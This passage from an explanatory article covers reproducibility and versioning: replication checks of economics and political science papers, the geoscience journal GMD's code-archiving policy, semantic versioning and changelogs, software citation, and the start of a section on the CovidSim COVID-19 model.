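Xu and Yang conclude that active checking, and not just compulsory deposits, drove the improvement, but their figures are better evidence for the effect of deposits. Of the 147 papers that were not fully reproducible, 109 had no package and another 24 relied on restricted data. Where the data and code were usable, 237 of 251 papers (94.4%) were fully reproducible, and failures were rare in every period. The Journal of Politics reached 81.2% even though it did no checks of its own in the first six of its eleven "after" years. Checking may still have helped, for instance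 by making authors upload complete packages, but comparing the years just before and after each journal began its checks would be a better test.

The effect of the rules is also hard to separate from that of other changes over the same years. The three journals changed their rules within about a year of each other, and Xu and Yang had no comparison group of journals that kept their old ones. Some early failures may be due to packages that have since disappeared. In an earlier project on 67 papers, Xu and other colleagues had obtained every package, but 12 were no longer publicly available when the new workflow was run. On the other hand, authors who shared their files before they had to were probably more careful than most, which would make the early packages look unusually good.

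Anyone citing this paper needs to specify the version. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, Xu and Yang reported on 92 papers and found that every one with accessible data and code was reproducible. They added the sample of 384, with its 94.4% rate, in the March version.

### What a passed check leaves open

Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of the studies they checked, not counting trivial faults such as broken file paths. Some authors had duplicated large numbers of observations, mislabelled the main variable or used a different statistical method from the one in the article. Not all of the errors affected the conclusions. The true share of studies with errors is probably higher than 25%, because the teams checking them often had no raw data or cleaning code to inspect. Most of the studies checked came from journals with a data editor.

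The teams also tested robustness by changing the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, such as dropping outliers or adding control variables. Of the results that had been statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction. The share was 87% when teams brought in new data, 64% when they changed the sample, and only 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome, though the 45% comes from just 96 tests.

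These percentages depend on which changes the teams chose to make, and more experienced teams found lower robustness. After the teams discussed their reports with the original authors, some disagreement remained over 23% of the articles. Nobody still disputed that a coding error existed, although some authors thought theirs was unimportant. Most of the disagreement was about whether an alternative analysis was valid, which is much harder to settle than whether a program returns a certain number.

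The 2024 working paper covered the same 110 articles and gave nearly the same figures for reproducibility and coding errors. It reported about 70% robustness from 5,511 re-analyses, whereas the 2026 supplement lists 6,583. In the 2024 abstract, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that the effect was smaller than the original in 52% of re-analyses, and in the 2026 abstract that the median re-analysis effect was 99% of the original. These are compatible because a median just below 100% means that slightly more than half of the effects shrank.

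Some teams rewrote the analysis in different statistical software, which is a harder test than rerunning the original code. In 23 such attempts, they found major differences for 3 studies and minor ones for 10.

Rerunning or rewriting a program does not test its assumptions. If a forecaster guesses that time horizons double every four months and stores that guess in a file, anyone with the package will get the same forecast, however poor the guess. The README should at least include the source of the four-month figure so that readers can dispute it.

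### Confidential data, slow programs and random numbers

Around half of the papers in leading economics journals use data that are not public, often because the data come from government records or belong to a company. In these cases, the AEA still requires authors to publish their code, including the code that cleaned the data. They must also keep the data and code for at least five years after publication and give reasonable help to people who want to replicate the work. Authors who are allowed to share the data privately can give the Data Editor a copy that he will not publish, or an outside checker who already has access can run the code. Vilhuber and colleagues point out that this check may be the only independent one such a paper ever gets.

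When nobody outside the team can get the data in time, the student can assess only the documentation. One of the laboratory's training exercises uses a paper based on Scandinavian population registers, and trainees write the whole report without running any code. A paper can therefore go through the process without anyone reproducing its numbers. Missing data may also affect only part of a paper. Xu and Yang reproduced 31 of the 35 coefficients in a study of vote buying in Colombia, but the other four depended on a survey file that its owner does not let authors redistribute. For such cases, they suggest artificial data with a similar structure, or a secure computer on which outsiders can run code without seeing the records.

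Long running times are easier to deal with. Authors must state the hardware they used and the expected running time, separately for each part of the package if the parts differ greatly. If the raw data would take too long to process, authors also deposit the cleaned data, and a checker can start from there. Modellers with a slow simulation could likewise deposit the output of every run, so that others could recompute the median without repeating the runs. That would confirm the summary but not the simulation itself, so a checker with a powerful computer might still rerun part of it.

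The evidence on packages is weakest for the papers that most resemble forecasting models. Xu and Yang excluded simulation results, and their workflow cannot yet handle studies that need very long computations. A quarter of the teams in Brodeur's project said the time needed to reproduce the results had influenced their choice of paper, which probably made slow programs less likely to be tested. The AEA's laboratory checks simulations, but its published totals do not separate them from other papers.

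Random numbers cause a different problem. One of Brodeur's teams reran a package in a newer version of R, a statistical programming language, and about half of the study's main claims no longer held. Version 3.6.0 of R had changed the default method for generating random numbers, so the same seed could produce different draws. Modellers therefore need to record the software version together with the seed. The AEA's policy has no separate rule on seeds, but it requires authors to list software versions and every step needed to reproduce the results. Xu and Yang follow good practice in their own paper by reporting both the seed and the number of random resamples behind one set of error margins.

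A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate. With only 100 runs of the toy model, the estimated probability of arrival in 2028 would usually fall between 0.27 and 0.45, depending on the seed, although the true value is 0.36. With 10,000 runs, the range is much narrower. A modeller should therefore try several seeds before publishing one, and add runs if the conclusion changes between them.

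### Changing a package after publication

Once the Data Editor accepts a package, it becomes the version of record for that paper. Authors can still revise it, and the American Economic Association's *Policy on Revisions of Data and Code Deposits* (2020) distinguishes minimal from substantive changes. Minimal changes include clearer instructions and any other edit that does not affect how the program computes the paper's tables and figures. A change is substantive if it could alter those tables or figures. New data or code always count as substantive, even if they only make the package easier to reproduce.

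The AEA Data Editor's *A short example of how to update a replication package* (2022) describes one such update. The Data Editor accepted the package in November 2019, although his staff had been unable to get all the data, and the article appeared in April 2020. In January 2021 the author asked to add files that were missing from the deposit. The second version came out in October 2022, with the changelog that the AEA requires. The first version is still online under its own DOI, a permanent identifier, and carries a banner that directs readers to the newer one.

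Adding a file is a simple case because it doesn't change the article's conclusions. For a more serious problem, the Data Editor suggests a new article or an entry on a public website that collects reproduction attempts. Other journals have less detailed rules. Under Economic Inquiry's *Data Availability Policy*, the editor deals with faulty packages case by case and may retract the paper if the fault is serious.

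All of these rules assume that a package belongs to one article whose numbers shouldn't change. Forecasters may update their numbers every few months, and nearly every update would be a substantive change under the AEA's definition. If they kept revising a single package, readers could lose track of which files belonged to which forecast. Archiving a separate package for each published forecast would be safer. Some geoscience journals similarly require the exact version of the model code behind each paper.

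## Version numbers and archived code in geoscience modelling

Climate scientists use and revise the same models for decades. Añel, García-Rodríguez and Rodeiro (2021) report in *Current status on the need for improved accessibility to climate models code* that some models still depend on code written up to fifty years ago. Developers add processes, replace components and fix errors almost continually, so one model name can refer to many different programs. Unlike an economics replication package, which belongs to a single article, a climate model may supply results for many articles, each based on whichever version the researchers had at the time.

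Until the journal *Geoscientific Model Development* (GMD) began in 2008, modellers had few places to describe a model in full. Its founding editors, Lunt, Annan and colleagues (2010), recalled in GMD that modellers often had to spread a description over several papers about results, and might never publish crucial parts of it. Some laboratories wrote detailed internal reports, but outsiders had trouble getting them. According to Annan, Hargreaves and colleagues (2013), in *The publication of geoscientific model developments v1.0*, in the worst cases researchers cited a description of a version far removed from the one they had run.

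### Numbered versions and update papers

A paper that describes a model in GMD must have the model's name and version number, or another unique identifier, in its title. Before the editors introduced this rule in 2013, some authors did not give the version anywhere in the manuscript. The first paper on a model covers the underlying science, the way the program solves the equations, and examples of output. Later papers describe what has changed. The journal links the papers on one model in an open-ended online collection, such as the one for the climate model FAMOUS.

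Geoscientific Model Development's *Manuscript types* allows a corrigendum only for mistakes in a paper, and calls for a new paper if the mistake is in the model itself. The old paper therefore remains a correct description of the old version, including its faults. When several groups run the same experiment on their own models, the organisers also give version numbers to the instructions and the boundary conditions, the outside circumstances that every group must assume.

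To illustrate what an update paper adds, suppose that version 1.0 is the small trend model described in the section on ODD, and that version 1.1 differs only in drawing a new doubling time every month.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws of the doubling time | One per run | One per month |
| Median crossing date | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| Average time to crossing | 40 months | About 30 months |

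The median moves ten months later, while the average moves about ten months earlier. Someone who saw only the two medians might think the authors now expected slower progress, or faster progress if they saw only the averages. Readers can see that neither conclusion is true if the authors name both versions, state the changed rule and report both sets of results.

García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026), in *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, compared the code of two generations of the French climate model IPSL. Their score for code quality rose from 3.97 out of 10 for IPSL-CM5 to 4.64 for IPSL-CM6, and they attribute the gain partly to the developers' use of an analysis tool that García-Rodríguez and colleagues had built. The score depends on features such as comments and nested loops, so readers can't use it to tell whether the newer version simulates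 the climate better or why its results differ. They need the modellers' own account of the changes for that. The version names are also inexact, since three configurations of IPSL-CM5 took part in one international comparison of climate models.

### Why a live repository is not an archive

A modelling team may have to describe a couple of million lines of code in 20 to 30 pages. Ham, Hargreaves and colleagues (2019), in *The publication of geoscientific model developments v1.2*, point out that authors inevitably omit details, including some that matter, such as traps that stop the program from crashing. The program may also have bugs that stop it from doing what the paper describes. A reader who doubts a result therefore needs the source code as well as the paper.

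The archived code has to be the version that produced the result, which may no longer be the version the team uses. Most authors in Geoscientific Model Development (GMD) develop their models with Git, a program that records successive changes, and many share the code on sites such as GitHub. These sites keep old versions, but the owner can delete the whole project or move it elsewhere, and the version labels may stop working after the move. Project websites are no safer, because institutions redesign them and drop material from finished projects. GMD's editors encourage authors to use GitHub for development but do not accept it as an archive.

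An acceptable archive must have enough institutional support to last for decades, prevent authors from removing files on their own, and give the exact version of the code a permanent identifier. Many authors use Zenodo, a free archive that can copy each GitHub release automatically. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2021) similarly recommends that authors share analysis code on an open platform such as GitHub and also preserve it in a repository.

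Authors end each paper in Geoscientific Model Development with a section on code and data availability. In the template from the journal's *Model code and data policy*, they first say where to find the current version of the model and under what licence. They then cite the archived copy of the exact version used in the paper, together with the input data and the scripts that run the model and draw the plots. The editors want scripts for every step because even the author cannot reliably reconstruct data processing done by hand.

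Authors must archive their code by the time they submit the manuscript, because GMD publishes manuscripts for open discussion during review and commenters need the matching code. If the code changes in response to reviews, the authors archive it again and cite the new copy in the final paper. Some authors object that this leaves old, faulty code online permanently. The editors reply that archives can direct visitors to a newer version, and that the availability section can name a preferred download location.

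GMD does not check code the way the American Economic Association's laboratory does. Referees may compile a model and run test cases, but the journal does not formally review the code. An archived copy therefore shows which code the authors say they ran, but does not confirm that it produces their results. The editors do not expect a rerun to match exactly, because different computers and compilers (programs that translate source code for a machine) can slightly alter the calculations. Annan and colleagues ask instead for "scientific reproducibility". A climate model's simulated weather on a given day may differ between runs, but its long-term averages should agree closely enough to support the same conclusions.

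### Three numbered versions of the policy

The editors give their policy version numbers, as they ask modellers to do with models. They published version 1.1 as *The publication of geoscientific model developments v1.1* (Hargreaves, Kerkweg and colleagues, 2015) and marked the changed sentences in bold. The table compares the three versions.

| | v1.0 (2013) | v1.1 (2015) | v1.2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
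| Papers that need an availability section | Those based mainly on a specific model | All | All |
| Code only on request | Allowed | Allowed but discouraged | Not enough |
| Code kept private by choice | Allowed with a stated reason | Allowed with a stated reason | Not allowed |
| Access to private code during review | Editors and referees | Editors, and referees if legally possible | Editors and referees |

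Most of the rules became stricter, but the one on referees' access became weaker in 2015 and was strengthened again only in 2019. Hargreaves and colleagues presented the 2015 change as a clarification of unclear wording, so readers would have to compare the full texts to see that the rule had weakened. The authors' summary of a model update can also obscure a change. Such summaries save readers a great deal of work, but readers need both complete versions of the model to check them.

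Version 1.2 is the latest of Geoscientific Model Development's *GMD editorials*, and the journal's current policy on code and data keeps its main requirements. The journal's web page on manuscript types, however, mixes wording from two versions. It says that offering a model through the authors' own website or by email "is not encouraged", which is the 2015 wording, and also that this "is not sufficient", which dates from 2019. The page also still provides for referees' access only where this is legally possible, whereas the current policy requires editors to reject manuscripts without such access. Readers can tell which wording is newer by checking the numbered editorials.

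### How far modellers comply

In 2013 the editors found that authors "very rarely" uploaded their code. In 2015 they complained that authors often had not thought about availability before submitting. In 2019 they complained that many manuscripts still needed improvement during review. Many authors had only linked to GitHub or a similar site. None of the three editorials gives a count.

Editors also enforce the policy in public comments on manuscripts. In one exchange, Juan Añel, an executive editor of GMD, rejected a Norwegian research archive because he was not convinced that it prevented depositors from deleting their files. The authors replied that the journal had published a paper in 2021 whose code was in the same archive. In December 2025 another team moved its code and data to Zenodo at Añel's request, and two days later he confirmed that the manuscript complied. Some authors still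 submit manuscripts without a suitable archive six years after the rule became strict.

Añel and his colleagues also tested whether outsiders can get the code of climate models. Their 2021 survey covered 26 models from the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups around the world run the same experiments. García-Rodríguez, then a master's student, wrote to modelling teams without saying that he worked with climate scientists. He wrote again after two weeks, and three weeks later revealed who his colleagues were. After several months, the group had obtained 10 models, only three of them without difficulty. Seven teams refused to share, four did not answer, and five offered no obvious way to contact them. These results support the journal's decision to stop accepting papers that offer their code only on request.

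The 2026 survey by García-Rodríguez and colleagues covers the first six phases of CMIP, which began in 1995. They obtained 59 of 262 model versions, or 23%. (One sentence in the paper gives the total as 121, but that is the number of coupled models, of which they obtained 18.) They obtained no models from the first two phases because nobody had preserved the code. The survey shows that model code can be lost when no journal or funder requires an archive. It does not measure compliance with GMD's policy, since it covers models rather than papers and many of the models are older than the journal.

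### Licences, size and credit

Licences are the hardest obstacle. Some institutions own the code and will not release it, and some teams use components that belong to others. The editors chose to accept papers on such models because rejecting them all would exclude some of the most important models in the field. Authors must explain the restriction, give editors and referees confidential access and publish whatever parts they can. Ham, Hargreaves and colleagues concede that this exception compromises the journal's scientific standards.

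Añel and colleagues are stricter and argue that nobody should accept a result as scientifically valid if its code cannot be published. Yet they write that there is no reason to doubt the climate findings from the models they surveyed, even though they could not obtain most of those models. These statements are consistent only if "valid" means "open to checking" rather than "probably true". The journal's compromise seems more reasonable. Secret code removes one important way of finding errors, but scientists can still compare a model's output with observations and with other models.

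Añel and colleagues obtained six of seven models from the United States but three of seven from the European Union. They suggest that American modellers may share more partly because work by US federal employees is in the public domain.

A practical objection is that an experiment with a large climate model can occupy a supercomputer for months, so few readers could repeat it. GMD does not ask readers to do so. Authors supply small test cases where they can, and readers who can't run the full model can still look up how the code handles a particular process. Large data files are harder to archive. In 2019 Zenodo's limit was 50 gigabytes, and the editors admitted that they had no general free solution for anything bigger.

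Modellers also get little reward for this work, because universities and funders tend to value new findings over well-documented code. The founders of *Geoscientific Model Development* hoped that citations of model papers would give developers recognition, and Ham, Añel and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal, still describe this as part of its purpose. However, Hargreaves and colleagues report that papers on major climate models from around 2011 and 2012 were cited very often, while the share of papers with no citations rose considerably in 2014 as more small technical papers came in. The journal's average number of citations per recent paper fell from 6.2 to 3.7 in a year. A developer who writes the first description of a large model can therefore expect more credit than one who documents its later corrections.

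## Semantic versioning, changelogs and the citation of versions

Geoscientific Model Development requires a version number in the title of a model paper but lets modellers decide what their numbers mean. A reader who sees a model go from version 1.0 to 1.1 can't tell whether the modellers corrected a comment in the code or rewrote the equations. Software developers have a common rule for version numbers because most programs use libraries (ready-made code that other people maintain), and a careless change to a popular library can break thousands of programs.

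### The rules for the three numbers

Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub, wrote the rule known as semantic versioning. The current version, *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, requires developers to first declare a public interface, usually called an API (application programming interface). The interface is the set of functions that other programs may use, with a description of what each one takes and returns. Until developers declare it, nobody can say whether a change is compatible with it.

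Every release gets a number with three parts: major, minor and patch. Developers raise the patch number when a release contains only bug fixes and existing programs will keep working. They raise the minor number when they add something to the interface or deprecate part of it (mark it for later removal). They must raise the major number for any incompatible change to the interface, known as a breaking change. Raising one part resets the parts to its right to zero. The parts are whole numbers, so 1.10.0 comes after 1.9.0.

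Suppose a library has one function, `time_to_reach`. According to its documentation, the function takes a starting value, a target and a doubling time in months, and returns the number of months a steadily growing quantity needs to reach the target. Going from 5 to 160 takes five doublings, so with a doubling time of 4 months the answer is 20. After version 1.0.0, the developers publish three more releases.

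| Release | Change | Result for 5, 160 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.1 | If the quantity has already passed the target, the function returns 0 instead of a negative number | 20 |
| 1.1.0 | A second function, `value_after`, gives the size of the quantity after a chosen number of months | 20 |
| 2.0.0 | `time_to_reach` returns years instead of months | 1.67 |

A programmer who needs `value_after` can ask for any version from 1.1.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. A package manager, the tool that downloads libraries, will then install 1.1.1 or 1.2.0 automatically when they appear. Before moving to 2.0.0, the programmer has to look for lines that depend on the old units, because a program that printed "20 months" would otherwise print "1.67 months".

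Even the patch could cause trouble for anyone who used the negative numbers to work out how long ago a quantity had passed its target. The documented behaviour never included this, so 1.0.1 is correctly numbered, but *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, notes that programs frequently rely on behaviour that a library's authors never intended.

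Versions that begin with zero are for early development. Anything may change between 0.4.0 and 0.5.0, and the promise of compatibility starts only with 1.0.0, which many packages never reach. In *CratesBump*, Hassnain (2026) found that 84% of about 226,000 packages for the programming language Rust had never reached 1.0, although these packages accounted for 62% of all downloads. Rust's package manager works around this by treating the first nonzero number as the major one, so 0.5.0 counts as incompatible with 0.4.5.

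Developers must never alter a published release. If they find a mistake in 1.1.0, they publish the fix as 1.1.1, even if they find it within minutes. This is the most useful rule for anyone trying to reproduce a result, because two people who both have version 1.1.0 should have the same code.

### What a changelog adds to the commit history

A version number indicates, at best, what kind of change was made, but users also need to know what changed. Developers who use Git already have a complete record of commits, which are saved changes with a short message attached. But few users could learn much from this record, because commit messages are often unclear, many commits concern only the code's internal workings, and one change that matters to users may be spread over several commits.

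*Keep a Changelog*, a convention that the programmer Olivier Lacan started in 2014, calls for a separate list of notable changes, written for the people who use the software. The list starts with the newest version and gives a date for each one. The table shows how the commits for the example library might compare with its changelog.

| Release | Commit messages | Changelog entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.1 | "fix sign", "typo", "fix test", "merge branch" | Fixed: `time_to_reach` returns 0 if the quantity has already passed the target. It used to return a negative number. |
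| 1.1.0 | "start on new function", "rename variable", "tests pass now" | Added: `value_after` gives the size of the quantity after a chosen number of months. |
| 2.0.0 | "switch units", "update docs", "docs again" | Changed: **Breaking:** `time_to_reach` returns years instead of months. Multiply by 12 to get the old values. |

The convention has six headings: Added, Changed, Fixed, Deprecated for features that will be removed later, Removed for those that are gone, and Security for vulnerabilities. Developers list a change to existing behaviour under Fixed if the old behaviour was a bug, and under Changed otherwise. The same distinction would help readers of a forecast. A changelog for the toy model would have listed the correction of its programming error under Fixed and its authors' change of opinion under Changed.

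Readers tend to assume that a changelog is complete, so one that omits some notable changes can mislead them as much as no changelog at all. Developers who withdraw a faulty release should keep it in the list and mark it as withdrawn. They may also improve old entries, preferably noting the date of each correction. A language model can draft the changelog, but someone who knows the users still has to decide which changes matter to them.

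Lacan's project keeps a changelog for its own web page, which reached version 2.0.0 in June 2026. The maintainers chose a new major number because the advice had changed and some links to old sections no longer worked, although everyone's existing changelogs stayed valid. Another maintainer could have defended 1.2.0 by arguing that people depend on the format. Under the convention, developers should therefore state which interface their version numbers cover. They may also use other numbering schemes, including plain dates, if the changelog names the scheme.

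### Do developers follow the rules?

Researchers can test whether version numbers reliably indicate breaking changes by using a program to compare the interfaces of successive releases. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2014), in *Semantic versioning versus breaking changes*, did this for seven years of releases in Maven Central, a public collection of Java libraries. Around a third of all releases contained at least one breaking change, and the share was the same for minor and major releases, so programmers could learn little about compatibility from the version number.

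Arie van Deursen's blog post *Semantic Versioning?* (2014) gave more detail about the sample, which contained about 130,000 released files. Developers had removed more than 86,000 functions in minor releases without warning. Under the specification, they should deprecate a function in a minor release before removing it in a major one, but the team found no function for which anyone had done this. However, the sample ended in 2011, only two years after the first version of the specification appeared, so many of these developers had never committed to following it.

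In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) repeated the study, first applying a new method to the old collection and then extending it to releases up to 2018. The table gives the share of upgrades with at least one breaking change. Its first column comes from the longer journal version that Raemaekers and colleagues published after their 2014 paper.

| | Original study, to 2011 | Same collection, new method | New collection, to 2018 |
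|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades examined | 80,589 | 11,384 | 119,879 |
| Major | 35.9% | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |

(The counts behind the 50.1% actually give 50.9%.)

The first two columns cover the same period, so the differences between them come from the method. Under the new method, major upgrades broke something much more often than minor ones, so the version numbers were informative even before 2011. The original study had sorted releases by date. If developers released version 2.4 as a repair to their old version 2 after 3.0 had come out, the study compared 3.0 with 2.4 as though 2.4 were the successor. Ochoa and her team corrected this, kept only libraries that some outside project used, ignored parts of an interface that developers had marked as unstable, and replaced the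 original comparison tool with a more accurate one.

The second and third columns differ mostly because of change over time. The share of minor and patch upgrades with breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

Ochoa and colleagues contrast their results with the original study's, and their headline figure is that 83.4% of upgrades comply with semantic versioning. That figure counts every major upgrade and every 0.x upgrade as compliant, since those may break anything. Counting the original study's upgrades the same way gives about 75%, and applying the new method to the old collection gives 72.8%. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their summaries suggest. In the newer collection, one in five minor and patch upgrades still broke something, but only 7.9% of the programs that used these libraries were affected, because most of the breaking changes were to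 functions that none of them called.

Newer studies of other languages found similar problems. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined 124,532 upgrades of Go libraries. Overall, 86.3% of the upgrades complied with semantic versioning, but half of all the upgrades were 0.x versions, which could not break the rules. Of the minor and patch upgrades, 28.6% contained breaking changes. Compliance also improved over time, from 63.7% in September 2018 to 92.2% in March 2023.

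In the most recent study, from November 2026, Hassnain ran an automatic checker on a random sample of Rust releases and then read the code behind every warning. At least 14.9% of 101 minor releases and 8.7% of 103 patch releases broke the interface. Because the samples are small, the true rates could be anywhere from 9% to 23% for minor releases and from 5% to 16% for patch releases. Nearly all of the minor releases were 0.x versions, which Hassnain judged by the package manager's convention. An earlier study of the 1,000 most popular Rust packages found only 3.2%, and he could not establish which of several differences in method explains the gap.

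All of these percentages understate how common unexpected breaking changes are, because the tools compare interfaces and miss most changes in what a function does. If the developers of the example library had published the switch from months to years as 1.1.1, a checker would have found nothing wrong, since `time_to_reach` still takes three numbers and returns one. According to *Who Broke Me?* (2026), such changes in behaviour make up 68.1% of the changes that maintainers of JavaScript packages have themselves marked as breaking. Chen and colleagues reviewed 43 methods for detecting breaking changes and concluded that changes in behaviour remain hard to find automatically.

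### Identifiers for one version and for all of them

A version number helps readers only if researchers report which version they used. In 2015 and 2016 a working group of FORCE11, an organisation of researchers, librarians and publishers, drew up six principles for citing software, which *Software Citation in HEP* (2023) sets out for particle physicists. Researchers should treat software as a legitimate product of research (importance) and give scholarly credit to everyone who contributed to it (credit and attribution). A citation needs a unique, machine-readable identifier (unique identification). The identifier should outlast the software (persistence) and help readers get the software and its documentation (accessibility). Readers should also be able to find the specific version that the researchers used (specificity).

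Citing the article that first described a program satisfies few of these principles. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026), the product of a NASA-funded workshop, points out that such a citation gives no credit to people who joined the project after the article appeared. It also doesn't identify the version. The paper recommends that authors list the software itself in their references, with its version number and a DOI where one exists. For code that has no release number yet, it recommends citing the Git commit hash.

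When a developer uploads a program to the archive Zenodo, it receives one DOI for that version and another for all versions together, and authors can easily cite the wrong one. The DOI for all versions leads to the newest. It suits a general statement, such as that many climate scientists use the program. A numerical result needs the DOI of the version that produced it, because the general DOI will lead later readers to different code once a new version is released.

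Developers can make it easier to cite the right version by adding a file called CITATION.cff to their project. It lists the title, authors, version, release date and DOI in a form that both people and computers can read, and GitHub uses it to produce a formatted reference. Van-Lane and colleagues consider such a file a standard part of any scientific program. If developers don't update the file for each release, however, GitHub will produce a reference to the wrong version.

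A DOI also depends on an archive that keeps the files unchanged. The Software Hash Identifier (SWHID), which grew out of the source code archive Software Heritage, avoids this dependence because it is computed from the content. A mathematical function turns a file or folder into a string of 40 characters, and changing a single comma gives a different string. An empty file has an identifier that begins `swh:1:cnt:e69de29b` on every computer. Anyone who receives a copy of a model can recompute the identifier to check whether the copy is exact. The check would also reveal if a developer had quietly altered a published release. Two SWHIDs don't show which version is newer or how the versions differ, so the identifier complements a version number. A folder's SWHID also can't go into a file inside that folder, since adding it would change the identifier.

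The preprint server arXiv adds v1, v2 and so on to a paper's identifier, keeps the earlier versions online, and sends readers to the newest if they leave out the suffix. The suffix counts revisions, whether they correct a misspelt name or, as with Xu and Yang's study of political science papers, add a much larger sample. It is unrelated to the version number of any model the paper describes, since either can be revised without the other.

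### A bad citation and a good one

Suppose that two invented modellers, Okafor and Lind, published the small trend model from the previous sections, and that another team used version 1.0 for a paper. The team might write:

> We used the Horizon Trend Model (Okafor and Lind 2026), which is available on GitHub.

Or they might put this in the reference list:

> Okafor, N. and Lind, P. (2026). Horizon Trend Model, version 1.0.0. Software. Zenodo. DOI 10.1234/trend.100. SWHID swh:1:dir:7c1e…

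(The DOI is invented as well, and a real SWHID would appear in full.)

| What a reader wants | From the first citation | From the second |
|---|---|---|
| The people to credit | The authors of the article | The authors of this version |
| The code | Whatever is on GitHub that day | Version 1.0.0 |
| The code after the project has left GitHub | Nothing | The archived copy |
| Proof that a copy is exact | None | The SWHID |
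| The median crossing date | June 2028, once version 1.1 is out | August 2027 |

A reader who follows the first citation after the release of version 1.1 will get a median ten months later than the one in the paper, and may conclude that the team made a mistake. If the old versions are still on GitHub, a patient reader could compare dates and guess which one the team used.

The second citation identifies the program but not how the team ran it. If they changed the doubling times, they have to state the new values in the paper or archive them with the results. The same goes for the seed. Van-Lane and colleagues would keep the versions of supporting libraries out of the reference list and record them in a separate file from which a computer can recreate the same installation.

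### How often papers name the version

Most papers don't identify the version of the software they used. The best-known evidence is a 2016 study by James Howison and Julia Bullard, who read 90 biology articles and found 286 mentions of software. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) summarises their results: the articles gave version information in 28% of cases, and a reader could recover a specific version in 5%. Between 31% and 43% of the mentions were formal citations, and the rest were less formal, often just a name in the text.

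Ninety biology articles from a decade ago are limited evidence of how forecasting models are cited today. Larger studies cited by Van-Lane and colleagues found an even lower share of formal citations, 16% to 25%. Of these formal citations, 84% to 89% were to an article instead of the software. The studies also exclude software that authors used but never mentioned. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* cites later work that found practice had not improved since 2015 and more than half of all mentions gave only the software's name.

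Better tools have not been enough to change how authors cite software. *Software Citation in Theory and Practice* (2018) reports that software already had more than 50,000 DOIs by that year, yet *The software space of science* (2026) still describes plain web addresses as the default way to refer to a code repository. Van-Lane and colleagues think journals have the most power to change authors' habits, because they can refuse a manuscript until its references are complete.

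### Small patches and large changes in a forecast

Semantic versioning protects programs that use other programs. People who read a forecast care about the result, and the size of a change to the interface is a poor guide to the size of the change in the result. Suppose version 1.0.0 of the toy model was the faulty program, which used one delay twice. The table shows how the next three releases would be numbered under semantic versioning.

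| Change | New version | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The program draws the two delays separately | 1.0.1 | Moves from 2028 to 2032 |
| The program can also report the most likely year | 1.1.0 | Stays at 2032 |
| The column "year" in the output file becomes "arrival" | 2.0.0 | Stays at 2032 |

The correction fixes a bug and leaves the commands and files looking the same, so it counts as a patch. Someone who paid attention only to major releases would notice a renamed column but miss a four-year shift in the result. A package manager might install 1.0.1 overnight, so that the same command gave 2028 one day and 2032 the next.

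The change to R's random numbers that altered an economics study's results came in version 3.6.0, which looks like a minor release. The machine learning library scikit-learn has changed the default values of some settings, so a program that leaves them unspecified can give different results even if its own code is unchanged. *Who Broke Me?* cites a study in which such changes affected 35% of the programs analysed.

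A forecast can also change without a new version number. If the modellers keep their probabilities in a separate file, they can edit that file and shift the median while the program stays at 2.0.0. The version number then identifies the program but not the forecast.

The specification lets developers release a bug fix as a major version if it would drastically affect a large audience, even though it is strictly a patch. If modellers also declared the median itself part of the public interface, nearly every revision would be a major one, and the version number would no longer distinguish a one-month correction from a new model. A numbering rule for forecasting models would need some other way to signal that results have changed.

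The changelog is a better place to record the cause of a change and its effect on the results, as in "Fixed: the program drew one delay and used it twice; the median moves from 2028 to 2032". To write such an entry, the modellers have to run the old and new versions with the same parameter settings, which is easy for a toy model but much harder for a large climate model.

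## Epidemic models and forecasts during COVID-19

Epidemiologists advising governments in early 2020 had to report results while they were still changing their models, before they could finish testing and documenting them. Imperial College London published results from one large simulation and later released a revised version of the code. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and archived them all, but it did not store the teams' code.

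### CovidSim and the March 2020 report

On 16 March 2020, a team led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated how far measures such as social distancing would reduce deaths and demand for hospital care. The estimates came from CovidSim, which simulates individual people and the households and other places that connect them. The model suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die without measures to slow the virus. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed, but Imperial did not immediately release the code.

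Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* traces part of CovidSim to peer-reviewed code from 2005 and 2006. The open-source project index Ecosyste.ms dates the model's GitHub repository to 24 March, eight days after the report. Outside software engineers then helped improve the program. One of them, the video game developer John Carmack, said in April that the bugs they fixed were generally in parts of the code that were switched off or never reached.

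The version that outsiders could later rerun differed from the one behind Report 9 in at least three ways.

| | Report 9 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations behind each result | One | Average of ten |
| Population data | Landscan, which is closed | WorldPop, which is open |
| Network linking households to places | Several threads built it at once | One thread builds it |

Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time. The order in which they finish may change from run to run, so the March program could build a slightly different network from the same seed.

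Some software engineers were scathing about the code. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, a Nature news story, quotes the descriptions "horrible" and "a buggy mess". The critic who called it horrible added that such shortcomings are to be expected from scientists, who usually aren't software specialists. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge thought much of the criticism of the engineering was perhaps justified, but he did not consider the code fundamentally flawed.

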